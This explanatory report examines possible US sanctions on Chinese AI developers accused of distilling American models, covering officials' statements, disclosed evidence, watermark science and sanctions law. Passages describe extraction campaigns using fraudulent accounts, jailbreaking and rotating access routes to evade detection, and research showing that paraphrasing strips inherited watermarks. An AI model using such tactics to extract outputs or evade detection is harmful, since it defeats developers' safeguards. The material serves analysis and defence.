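# How US Treasury sanctions could apply to Chinese AI models

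## What did Bessent threaten in July 2026, and why?

In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said twice in two days that the United States could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI). He accused them of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Bessent called this theft of intellectual property. His two statements differ in ways that affect what a sanction could cover.

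### The interview and the post

Bessent made the first statement on 21 July, in an interview with Fox Business. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he said that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", and that officials were "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese ones. A large language model is the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. A watermark usually means a pattern that a developer hides in a model's output so that it can later recognise the text as its own. Bessent said that if overseas models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He said officials would be "looking at that in the coming days or weeks", but gave no timetable for sanctions.

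Bessent said Chinese developers had made "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models to reconstruct their code and "thought process", and he likened the results to counterfeit goods. He also raised the milder possibility of requiring companies that deploy Chinese models to tell their customers, but gave no details. That requirement would fall mostly on American businesses, not on the developers he was accusing.

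Bessent made the second statement in a post on X on 22 July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quoted him as writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for firms from the People's Republic of China (PRC) that carry out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". The Entity List, which the Commerce Department keeps, not the Treasury, names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence.

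So the post added a second instrument and narrowed the target. In the interview, Bessent had described distillation in general as theft. In the post, the distillation had to be covert, be on an industrial scale, and "cross the line", which implies that some large, secret campaigns might be permitted. Bessent did not define the phrase. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, among others, made similar statements that week. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, read the posts as a coordinated signal and thought it practically certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the Entity List.

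### Weights, open-weight models and distillation

Training a model means finding the numbers, called weights, that make up the model. A very small model might predict the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another. Training finds the two numbers that best fit past sales, and anyone who has them can then predict prices without seeing the sales records. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and finding them takes a great deal of computing, but the result is still a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

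OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, usually under a licence, so that others can run the model themselves. In July 2026, for example, the American AI company Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in to its systems. Uren recounts that the safety restrictions on leading commercial models blocked the work because the analysis involved real attack commands. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events without sending sensitive data to anyone. Z.ai was not involved and could not have stopped it. Bessent and much of the press call such models "open source", a term that many engineers reserve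 for systems whose code and training data are also public.

Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. Suppose a bank uses a large model to sort customers' letters by subject, and finds it accurate but expensive. An engineer gives the large model 50,000 letters, keeps its answers, and trains a small model to reproduce them. The small model can now do this one job at a fraction of the price. Its weights come from training on those examples, and the large model's weights never leave its owner's computers. Bessent's remark about reconstructing code is therefore misleading if taken literally, because whoever distils a model sees and imitates only its outputs. His comparison with counterfeit goods is closer, since a counterfeiter also imitates a product without taking the original, though the Chinese developers, unlike counterfeiters, sell under their own names.

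Distillation is also a common technique. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) notes that many American companies have used it to make more efficient versions of their own models. A developer that distils its own model, or another company's with permission, takes nothing from anyone. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, but it accepts that distillation can be a legitimate way to train a system. It objects when competitors use the technique to acquire another laboratory's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, according to O'Brien (2026), *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in the week of Bessent's statements that legitimate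 distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

The administration's objection must therefore rest on how a developer obtained the outputs, and how many, since the training step is the same in every case. Axios read the officials' statements as treating small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, and industrial-scale distillation as theft if the developer used fraudulent accounts, evaded access restrictions or broke an American company's terms of use. The second category does not exactly match Bessent's post, because it would include a Chinese company that bought access openly and then trained on the answers on an industrial scale against the seller's terms, though that company would hardly have acted covertly.

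### Sanctions and export controls

Economic sanctions are legal prohibitions on dealing with particular people, organisations or countries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American ones. In blocking sanctions, the most familiar kind, OFAC adds a person or company to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), which freezes their property under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them. Bessent had used blocking sanctions against a theft of intellectual property five months before the interview. On 24 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, OFAC designated Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix LLC, which traded as Operation Zero, and several associates. They formed a Russia-based network that dealt in hacking tools, and the case concerned the theft and resale of American tools that were trade secrets. OFAC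 sanctioned the people and companies, not the stolen tools. Steptoe, another law firm, quotes Bessent's comment on the case: "If you steal US trade secrets, we will hold you accountable."

Export controls govern what may leave the United States and who may receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them for most commercial technology. Some controls apply to products. An advanced AI chip, for example, needs a licence for certain destinations whoever the buyer is. The Entity List, which Bessent mentioned, applies to named recipients. In November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list. One was a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies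 to Entity List* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the published rule, says that anyone sending the seven companies an item subject to the US export regulations needs a licence, and that officials will review applications under a "presumption of denial".

According to the same summary, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on the Entity List, and the Treasury joins it only "where appropriate". Bessent can direct OFAC, which is part of his own department, but he needs other departments to agree to an Entity List designation. Blocking sanctions stop Americans from buying from a sanctioned company as well as selling to it. The Entity List restricts what can be supplied to a company, with no general ban on obtaining things from it, although Axios reported that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access" without a licence.

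Both instruments normally start with a named target. In these cases, neither OFAC nor BIS had to decide what to do about something that thousands of strangers might already have.

### From the April memorandum to Kimi K3

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission, according to Lawfare. The White House took up the matter on 23 April in memorandum NSTM-4, signed by Kratsios. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the heads of executive departments and agencies as its addressees and gives its subject as "adversarial distillation". Its main assertion, quoted by Alper and Khanna for Reuters, was that the government had information that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems",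 meaning the most capable systems of their time. According to the memorandum, the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is asking, and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model gives what its developer trained it to withhold.

NSTM-4 named no company, as Defense One (2026) pointed out, and penalised nobody. In it, Kratsios committed the administration to working with American developers to identify such campaigns, build defences and look for ways to punish offenders. Lawfare doubted that this would worry China's laboratories much. Bessent's post three months later reused the memorandum's phrase "industrial-scale" and its emphasis on concealment to define the conduct he threatened to punish.

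The House Foreign Affairs Committee also unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

On 24 April the State Department took the accusation abroad in a cable to American diplomatic and consular posts around the world. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the department told diplomats to raise the extraction and distillation of American models with their foreign counterparts. Unlike NSTM-4, the cable named companies. It named DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had startled American investors in 2025, and, according to The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property*,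 Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The department sent a separate demarche, a formal diplomatic protest or request, for delivery in Beijing. Satter (2026), who saw the cable for Reuters, reports that its purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government". The foreign officials being warned were possible customers for Chinese models, so by April the administration was already trying to reduce demand as well as to deter copying.

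The administration imposed no penalties in the spring, and the reason seems to have been largely diplomatic. President Trump was due to visit Beijing in mid-May, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that Trump might not want to upset relations beforehand. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved Entity List entries for DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies, but that the administration was withholding them to avoid friction with Beijing. The administration had also hesitated in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories that year, and other officials drafted further measures, including limits on American companies that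 host Chinese models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped both efforts.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that anyone would soon be able to download. Uren cites three independent rankings that placed it near the top: third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models; second on the index of Vals AI, another tester; and first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building the visible parts of websites and apps. SiliconANGLE wrote that K3 matched the most advanced American models, but Moonshot said it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated K3's ability to carry out cyber operations and found it significantly below other frontier models.

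That was a commercial problem for those companies whatever the origin of K3's abilities. Chinese models cost less, and a growing number of American businesses were already turning to them. On 20 July, the day before Bessent's interview, Axios reported renewed momentum inside the administration for some kind of ban, which it attributed to more powerful Chinese models, new fears about cybersecurity and the departure of officials who had resisted earlier plans. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, said publicly that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Officials distanced themselves from the report of a ban, according to SiliconANGLE.

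The accusation of theft was politically useful because the administration had publicly committed itself to open models and could not easily attack Chinese ones for being open and cheap. Kratsios instead accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, which China's Commerce Ministry rejected. The accusation's political usefulness doesn't show that it is false, but it helps explain why Bessent spoke in July, when the administration had been making the same general accusation since April. Bessent also had reason to choose his words carefully, because a threat he had not yet carried out could give him leverage in talks with China on AI. The two governments planned the talks for September, and MeriTalk noted that he was to represent the United States.

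When Bessent gave his interview and published his post, Moonshot had announced K3 but had not released the weights. It released them on 27 July, five days after the post, so any later measure would have to account for copies beyond Moonshot's control.

### What remained a threat

Many reports of the interview, including Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), said that the United States might sanction Chinese *models*. The phrase is largely the press's, but Bessent's wording encouraged it. He spoke of overseas "models" that were stealing and of the ability to sanction "them", which literally means sanctioning the models. SiliconANGLE took him to mean the firms, and the X post supports that reading because it attributes the attacks to "PRC firms". The distinction matters legally. Sanctioning Moonshot would be an ordinary use of OFAC's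 lists, however controversial. Sanctioning Kimi K3 itself would require some rule that applies to a file, and Bessent announced no such rule.

Neither statement put a sanction into effect. Bessent asserted a power, promised to look into the matter and named two instruments the government might use, but he designated no company and issued no order. On 24 July the Chinese business magazine Caixin published *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026), whose headline also refers to sanctions on Chinese models. The article noted that the US government had not yet published specific evidence.

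In the weeks that followed, the White House was working out a framework under which developers would cooperate with the government before releasing certain models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), published on 5 August, reported that the text expressly ruled out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. Axios quoted one person who described limits on the use of Chinese models as "an access and procurement fight that's still being negotiated separately". The Entity List additions of November covered a subsidiary of Alibaba, itself a developer of open-weight models, but BIS did not cite distillation. It cited the risk that the listed companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. By 6 December 2026 the Treasury had announced no sanctions on any Chinese developer for distilling an American model.

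## What is the evidence that Chinese models were distilled from American ones?

To prove that a Chinese company distilled an American model, an accuser must show that the company collected the model's outputs in bulk and then trained its own model on them. American developers can observe the collection on their own computers, and they have published fairly detailed claims about it. They can't observe the training, and the public evidence for it is mostly indirect.

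### Anthropic's disclosures

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It said the three developers had used resellers, who spread requests across large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed.

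Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their pattern. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for a careful data analysis with full reasoning, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, suggest that somebody is building a training set, even though any one of them would look harmless. Anthropic then attributed each campaign to a company using IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It said it had high confidence in these attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

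The MiniMax case comes closest to linking the data collection to a particular model. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing fit MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic published only totals and one approximate example of a prompt, without account records or any of the exchanges. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued for export controls on chips in the same post. Some of the traffic may have had an innocent purpose. Engineers at a Chinese company who wanted Claude's help with everyday programming would also have needed irregular accounts, and Anthropic says one reseller network's traffic included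 requests from unrelated customers. But everyday programming would hardly explain 13 million exchanges concentrated on a few skills. Nor would it explain why DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer already completed, since such explanations are useful mainly as training material.

Anthropic then accused a much larger company, Alibaba, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June 2026, according to TechSpot. Reuters saw the letter and reported on it in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, carried by Euronext. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to The Next Web's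 *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators were after software engineering and "agentic" reasoning, the ability to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of other models' answers; politically safe versions of sensitive queries |
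| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering; agentic reasoning |

DeepSeek, the best known of the four, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the February total, and MiniMax for about four-fifths. The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. A developer therefore has to look at many accounts together to detect a campaign. Kyle Chan of Brookings told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

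### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its own accusation eleven days before Anthropic, in a memo of 12 February to the House select committee on competition with China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the main passages, in which OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs automatically "for distillation". Defense One quotes the memo as describing evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" American models. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had made a stronger claim in 2025, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

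Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid service. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT.

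DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the February memo. But DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

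Google's evidence concerns China much less directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also dated 12 February, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the attempt may have yielded little. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers "all over the world" and named no Chinese developer. Some later accounts overlook this, including Mahmood's April testimony to the House committee, which cited the document and listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation.

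### The accusation over Kimi K3

The American companies had accused Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns, and on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House linked one to a finished model. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, he wrote on X, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fable is one of Anthropic's leading models. Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation, which let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond at the time.

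Kratsios did not say where the information came from. Anthropic's records would show requests arriving by changing routes, but they would not directly show a platform inside Moonshot. He must have relied on an inference from the traffic, on somebody who knew the company, or on intelligence. The government may never have to publish its evidence, since a sanctions designation needs less proof than a criminal conviction. CyberScoop described Fable as recently released, so Moonshot probably had little time to train on its outputs before announcing K3 on 16 July. Those outputs could have improved the last stages of training, but they are unlikely to have shaped the whole model.

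Other experts were unpersuaded. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the day of Kratsios's post that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's GPT systems, according to Axios. But on 30 September, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

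By then several US agencies had issued a joint advisory on distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) mentions the advisory in its report on the Chinese commerce ministry's denial. In November, Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* described an investigation of more than 300 documents, which found that Chinese developers were training their systems on American models' responses on an industrial scale. American companies cannot see what a developer does with the outputs after collecting them, but documents such as the developer's training records may show it.

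### What a watermark could prove

Bessent seemed to be claiming, with his remark about watermarks, that Chinese models themselves carry evidence of their training. In the passage quoted in Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*, he named no model and described no test. A test for such evidence is possible in principle.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a simple text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from several plausible candidates. Before each choice, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. "Signed" might be green after "was" but red after "they". The text reads normally, and nobody without the key can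 tell which words are green.

Anyone with the key can count the green words. If half of all words are green, 1,000 words of unmarked text should contain about 500. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. A text with 560 green words is 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts.

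A student model, the one that distillation produces, can inherit the mark because it imitates the teacher's choice of words. If the teacher wrote "signed" after "was" slightly too often, the student will tend to do the same. The mark is usually fainter in the student, so the tester needs more text to detect it. Suppose 51 per cent of the student's words are green, where chance would give about 50 per cent. In 1,000 words, the excess is about 10 words, which is well within ordinary variation. In 100,000 words, it is about 1,000 words, more than six times the standard deviation of 158. Open-weight models suit this test well because the tester can download one and generate as much text as needed.

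In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues trained models on instructions and answers written by a watermarked model, then looked for traces of the watermark. With access to the student's weights, they could detect it even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, with odds of a false alarm below one in 100,000. But a distiller who expects a watermark can remove it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) found that some ways of paraphrasing the teacher's text before training eliminated the inherited watermark. Correcting the student's word choices after training also eliminated it, while preserving what the student had learned.

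Some kinds of distillation would leave no such mark. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers. A student model that learns from grades is trained on its own answers, not on Claude's text, so it has no green words to copy.

A positive result would also not show how the developer got the text. The developer might have collected it through fraudulent accounts, or found it on web pages where paying customers had posted it. It might also have trained on another Chinese model that already carried the mark, since CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer. The mark could also appear in American products built on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing a product on one of Moonshot's models. An accuser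 would therefore need account records as well as a watermark to show the covert, industrial-scale conduct that Bessent threatened to punish.

A watermark test also requires that the American developer watermarked its text. Google has done so in its Gemini app since 2024. Anthropic, whose model is at the centre of the K3 accusation, did not list a watermark among the signals it used to attribute the February campaigns. Bessent may have had an undisclosed test in mind, or he may have been using the word loosely to mean any resemblance between models.

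People often cite a model giving the wrong name for itself as evidence of distillation. China-US Focus discusses Moonshot's Kimi calling itself Claude. Distillation can cause this, because a model trained on Claude's replies may learn to introduce itself as Claude. Ordinary training on web pages can also cause it, since people have posted many conversations with Claude and ChatGPT online. A careful distiller would delete the name from the training text. A wrong name, a familiar tone or a favourite phrase is therefore a reason to look further, but little more. Nobody knows how often an undistilled model would show these features, whereas the watermark test gives the probability of a false positive.

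### How much distillation contributed

Even if every accusation is true, it is unclear how much the Chinese models' abilities depend on distillation. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it published no measurement of this. The White House was more guarded in its April memorandum on distillation, in which Kratsios wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

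The volume of text gives a rough idea of what the developers might have gained. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which cites his estimate, compares this with the worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even divided among the three companies, the extracted text would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

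That overstates the comparison. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, but the shares were far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set, while MiniMax's share would be well over 100 billion. The disclosed campaigns therefore suggest a large potential benefit for MiniMax and a modest one for DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek ran others that Anthropic missed. Token counts alone cannot establish how much either company benefited, because a few well-chosen examples may teach a model more than many routine ones.

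CNAS has a better argument from the companies' behaviour. They are technically skilled and compete in a harsh market, and they went to considerable trouble to get these outputs, so they presumably found them useful. CNAS also cites remarks by Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that Epoch AI has made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular tests. This is decent evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how far a company like Moonshot would have got without it.

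Two specialists who testified to Congress in April thought distillation had given Chinese developers real but limited help. Helen Toner is interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought it unlikely that this was the only or even the main reason they keep up. She explained that a developer can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by generating training data, but cannot obtain a whole model that way. Chan (2026) told the House committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent", and pointed to published Chinese research that American specialists recognise as original. Moonshot, for example, has developed a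 design that lets a model handle very long texts with much less computing and memory.

Properly measuring how much distillation contributed to a Chinese model would require training the model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this, because outsiders lack access to the starting model, the developer's own data and the distilled data, and each full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are a poor substitute because they fit more than one explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or because developers with limited money concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

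The only evidence about K3 itself is informed opinion. Uren reports that Dean Ball wrote that distillation could not explain away its performance. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, so he has no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot. Lambert, whose estimate CNAS used to show the scale of the problem, also thinks that people exaggerate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Neither view contradicts Kratsios's accusation, because Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale and still owe most of K3's ability to its own work.

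## Which sanctions powers could Treasury use, and does distillation meet their tests?

Treasury could probably use a 2015 executive order on malicious cyber activity to freeze the assets of a Chinese developer that distilled an American model through false accounts. It would not first have to persuade a court that distillation is theft. A federal law against foreign theft of trade secrets fits less well, because the answers a model gives to paying customers may not be secrets. The president could avoid that problem by issuing a new order that explicitly covered this conduct.

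### From an emergency to a designation

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad and endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president then issues an executive order that sets out whom the government may sanction, for what conduct and with what consequences. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely renew most of them. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

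The order usually lets the Treasury choose the targets. If OFAC wanted to designate Moonshot AI, which the White House accuses of distilling Anthropic's Fable, its staff would compile an administrative record of evidence that Moonshot meets the order's criteria. The record could include Anthropic's account logs, press reports and classified intelligence, and the evidence would not have to be admissible in a criminal trial. After consulting the State and Justice departments, OFAC would add Moonshot to the SDN List without warning, so that the company couldn't move its money first. Moonshot could then petition OFAC for removal or sue.

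The court would review whether OFAC had followed the law and had reasonable support in its file, rather than decide afresh whether Moonshot had distilled Fable. Judges defer heavily to the government on national security. The Russian industrialist Oleg Deripaska sued over his 2018 designation and lost, first in the district court and then, in 2022, on appeal. IEEPA allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. So Anthropic's account records, which outsiders cannot check, might well be enough for a designation. Judges defer less on points of law. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so they would not simply accept the government's view of what counts as a trade secret.

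On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that regulating does not include taxing. The ruling hardly affects ordinary sanctions, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to block and prohibit dealings in foreign property. Four days after the ruling, OFAC sanctioned the Operation Zero network of exploit dealers under an IEEPA order.

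The ruling would matter if the administration tried a less conventional measure, such as charging American companies a fee for each use of Kimi K3, which would look much like a tariff. Three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that a president can claim powers of vast economic importance only if Congress has clearly granted them. Opponents of an order banning Chinese models throughout the economy could quote that reasoning, but a majority of the court did not adopt it.

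The administration has four main options for sanctions.

| Power | What the government must find | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber sanctions order (EO 13694) | Misappropriation by computer for commercial gain, or unauthorised access, that threatens the United States | Blocking |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, significant theft of trade secrets that poses a significant threat | For a company, at least five penalties from a list of twelve |
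| A new order on distillation | Whatever conduct the president specifies | Anything from a narrow ban to blocking |
| List of Chinese military-industrial companies | Activity in China's defence or surveillance-technology sector | A ban on Americans trading the company's public securities |

### The cyber sanctions order

President Obama issued Executive Order 13694 in April 2015 to punish foreign hackers and those who profit from their work. It originally covered the misappropriation of trade secrets and economic resources, among other things, for commercial or competitive advantage, if this posed a significant threat to the country. In January 2025, President Biden extended it to "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information" and removed the requirement that the threat be significant. President Trump later limited the order to foreign persons.

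MiniMax illustrates how the test would apply. According to Anthropic, it acted from abroad and by computer, using fraudulent accounts for 13 million exchanges to get outputs for a competing product. OFAC would also have little trouble showing a threat, because the White House and the State Department have both described such campaigns as a danger to American interests, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgement.

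OFAC would have most difficulty specifying what MiniMax misappropriated. If it said intellectual property, MiniMax's lawyers would ask which patent, copyright or trade secret it meant. "Economic resources" is a looser term and could cover computing time obtained by deception, but that time was not worth much. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, Nathan Lambert's estimate of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for all three February campaigns comes to $2.25 million to $6 million, and the resellers may have paid much of that. The American developers' main complaint is the loss of a competitive lead, which the order does not mention. Just Security concludes only that the order "might reach this conduct".

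OFAC could avoid the question of what was taken by relying on another ground that Biden added, which covers gaining or trying to gain unauthorised access to an American's computers. OFAC's guidance on the order lists bypassing protective measures as an example of malicious cyber activity. That seems to describe a company that opens accounts under false names because the seller has barred it, and opens more whenever the seller closes them.

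The order also covers anyone who gives material support to such activity, which could include the resellers. In 2026, OFAC designated First VPN Service, which hid the origin of its customers' internet traffic, and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. The company had told customers that it kept no logs and would not cooperate with police, and Rashevskyi had used false identities to rent equipment. Resellers of Claude accounts also hide who their customers are and deceive the supplier. However, First VPN advertised on criminal forums, whereas a reseller may also serve thousands of Chinese programmers who only want help with their work. Ransomware is also plainly a crime, while a reseller could be liable for supporting distillation only if the distillation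 itself met the order's test.

### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law in January 2023, sounds closest to Bessent's accusation. It applies to foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must also be reasonably likely to result in a "significant threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, or have materially contributed to one. The cyber order's test is easier to meet because it covers more than trade secrets and the threat need not be significant.

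But once the government has shown a theft, PAIPA reaches further, covering the responsible company's chief executive and directors as well as the company itself. It also covers anyone who knowingly benefited, so it could extend to a second Chinese developer that trained on MiniMax's outputs, if that developer knew where MiniMax's abilities came from.

For a company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The list includes blocking, Entity List designation, a ban on large loans from American banks, exclusion from government contracts, a ban on American investment in the company's shares and the exclusion of its officers from the United States. He could therefore choose five milder penalties without blocking the company's property. He can also waive the penalties if he considers a waiver to be in the national interest.

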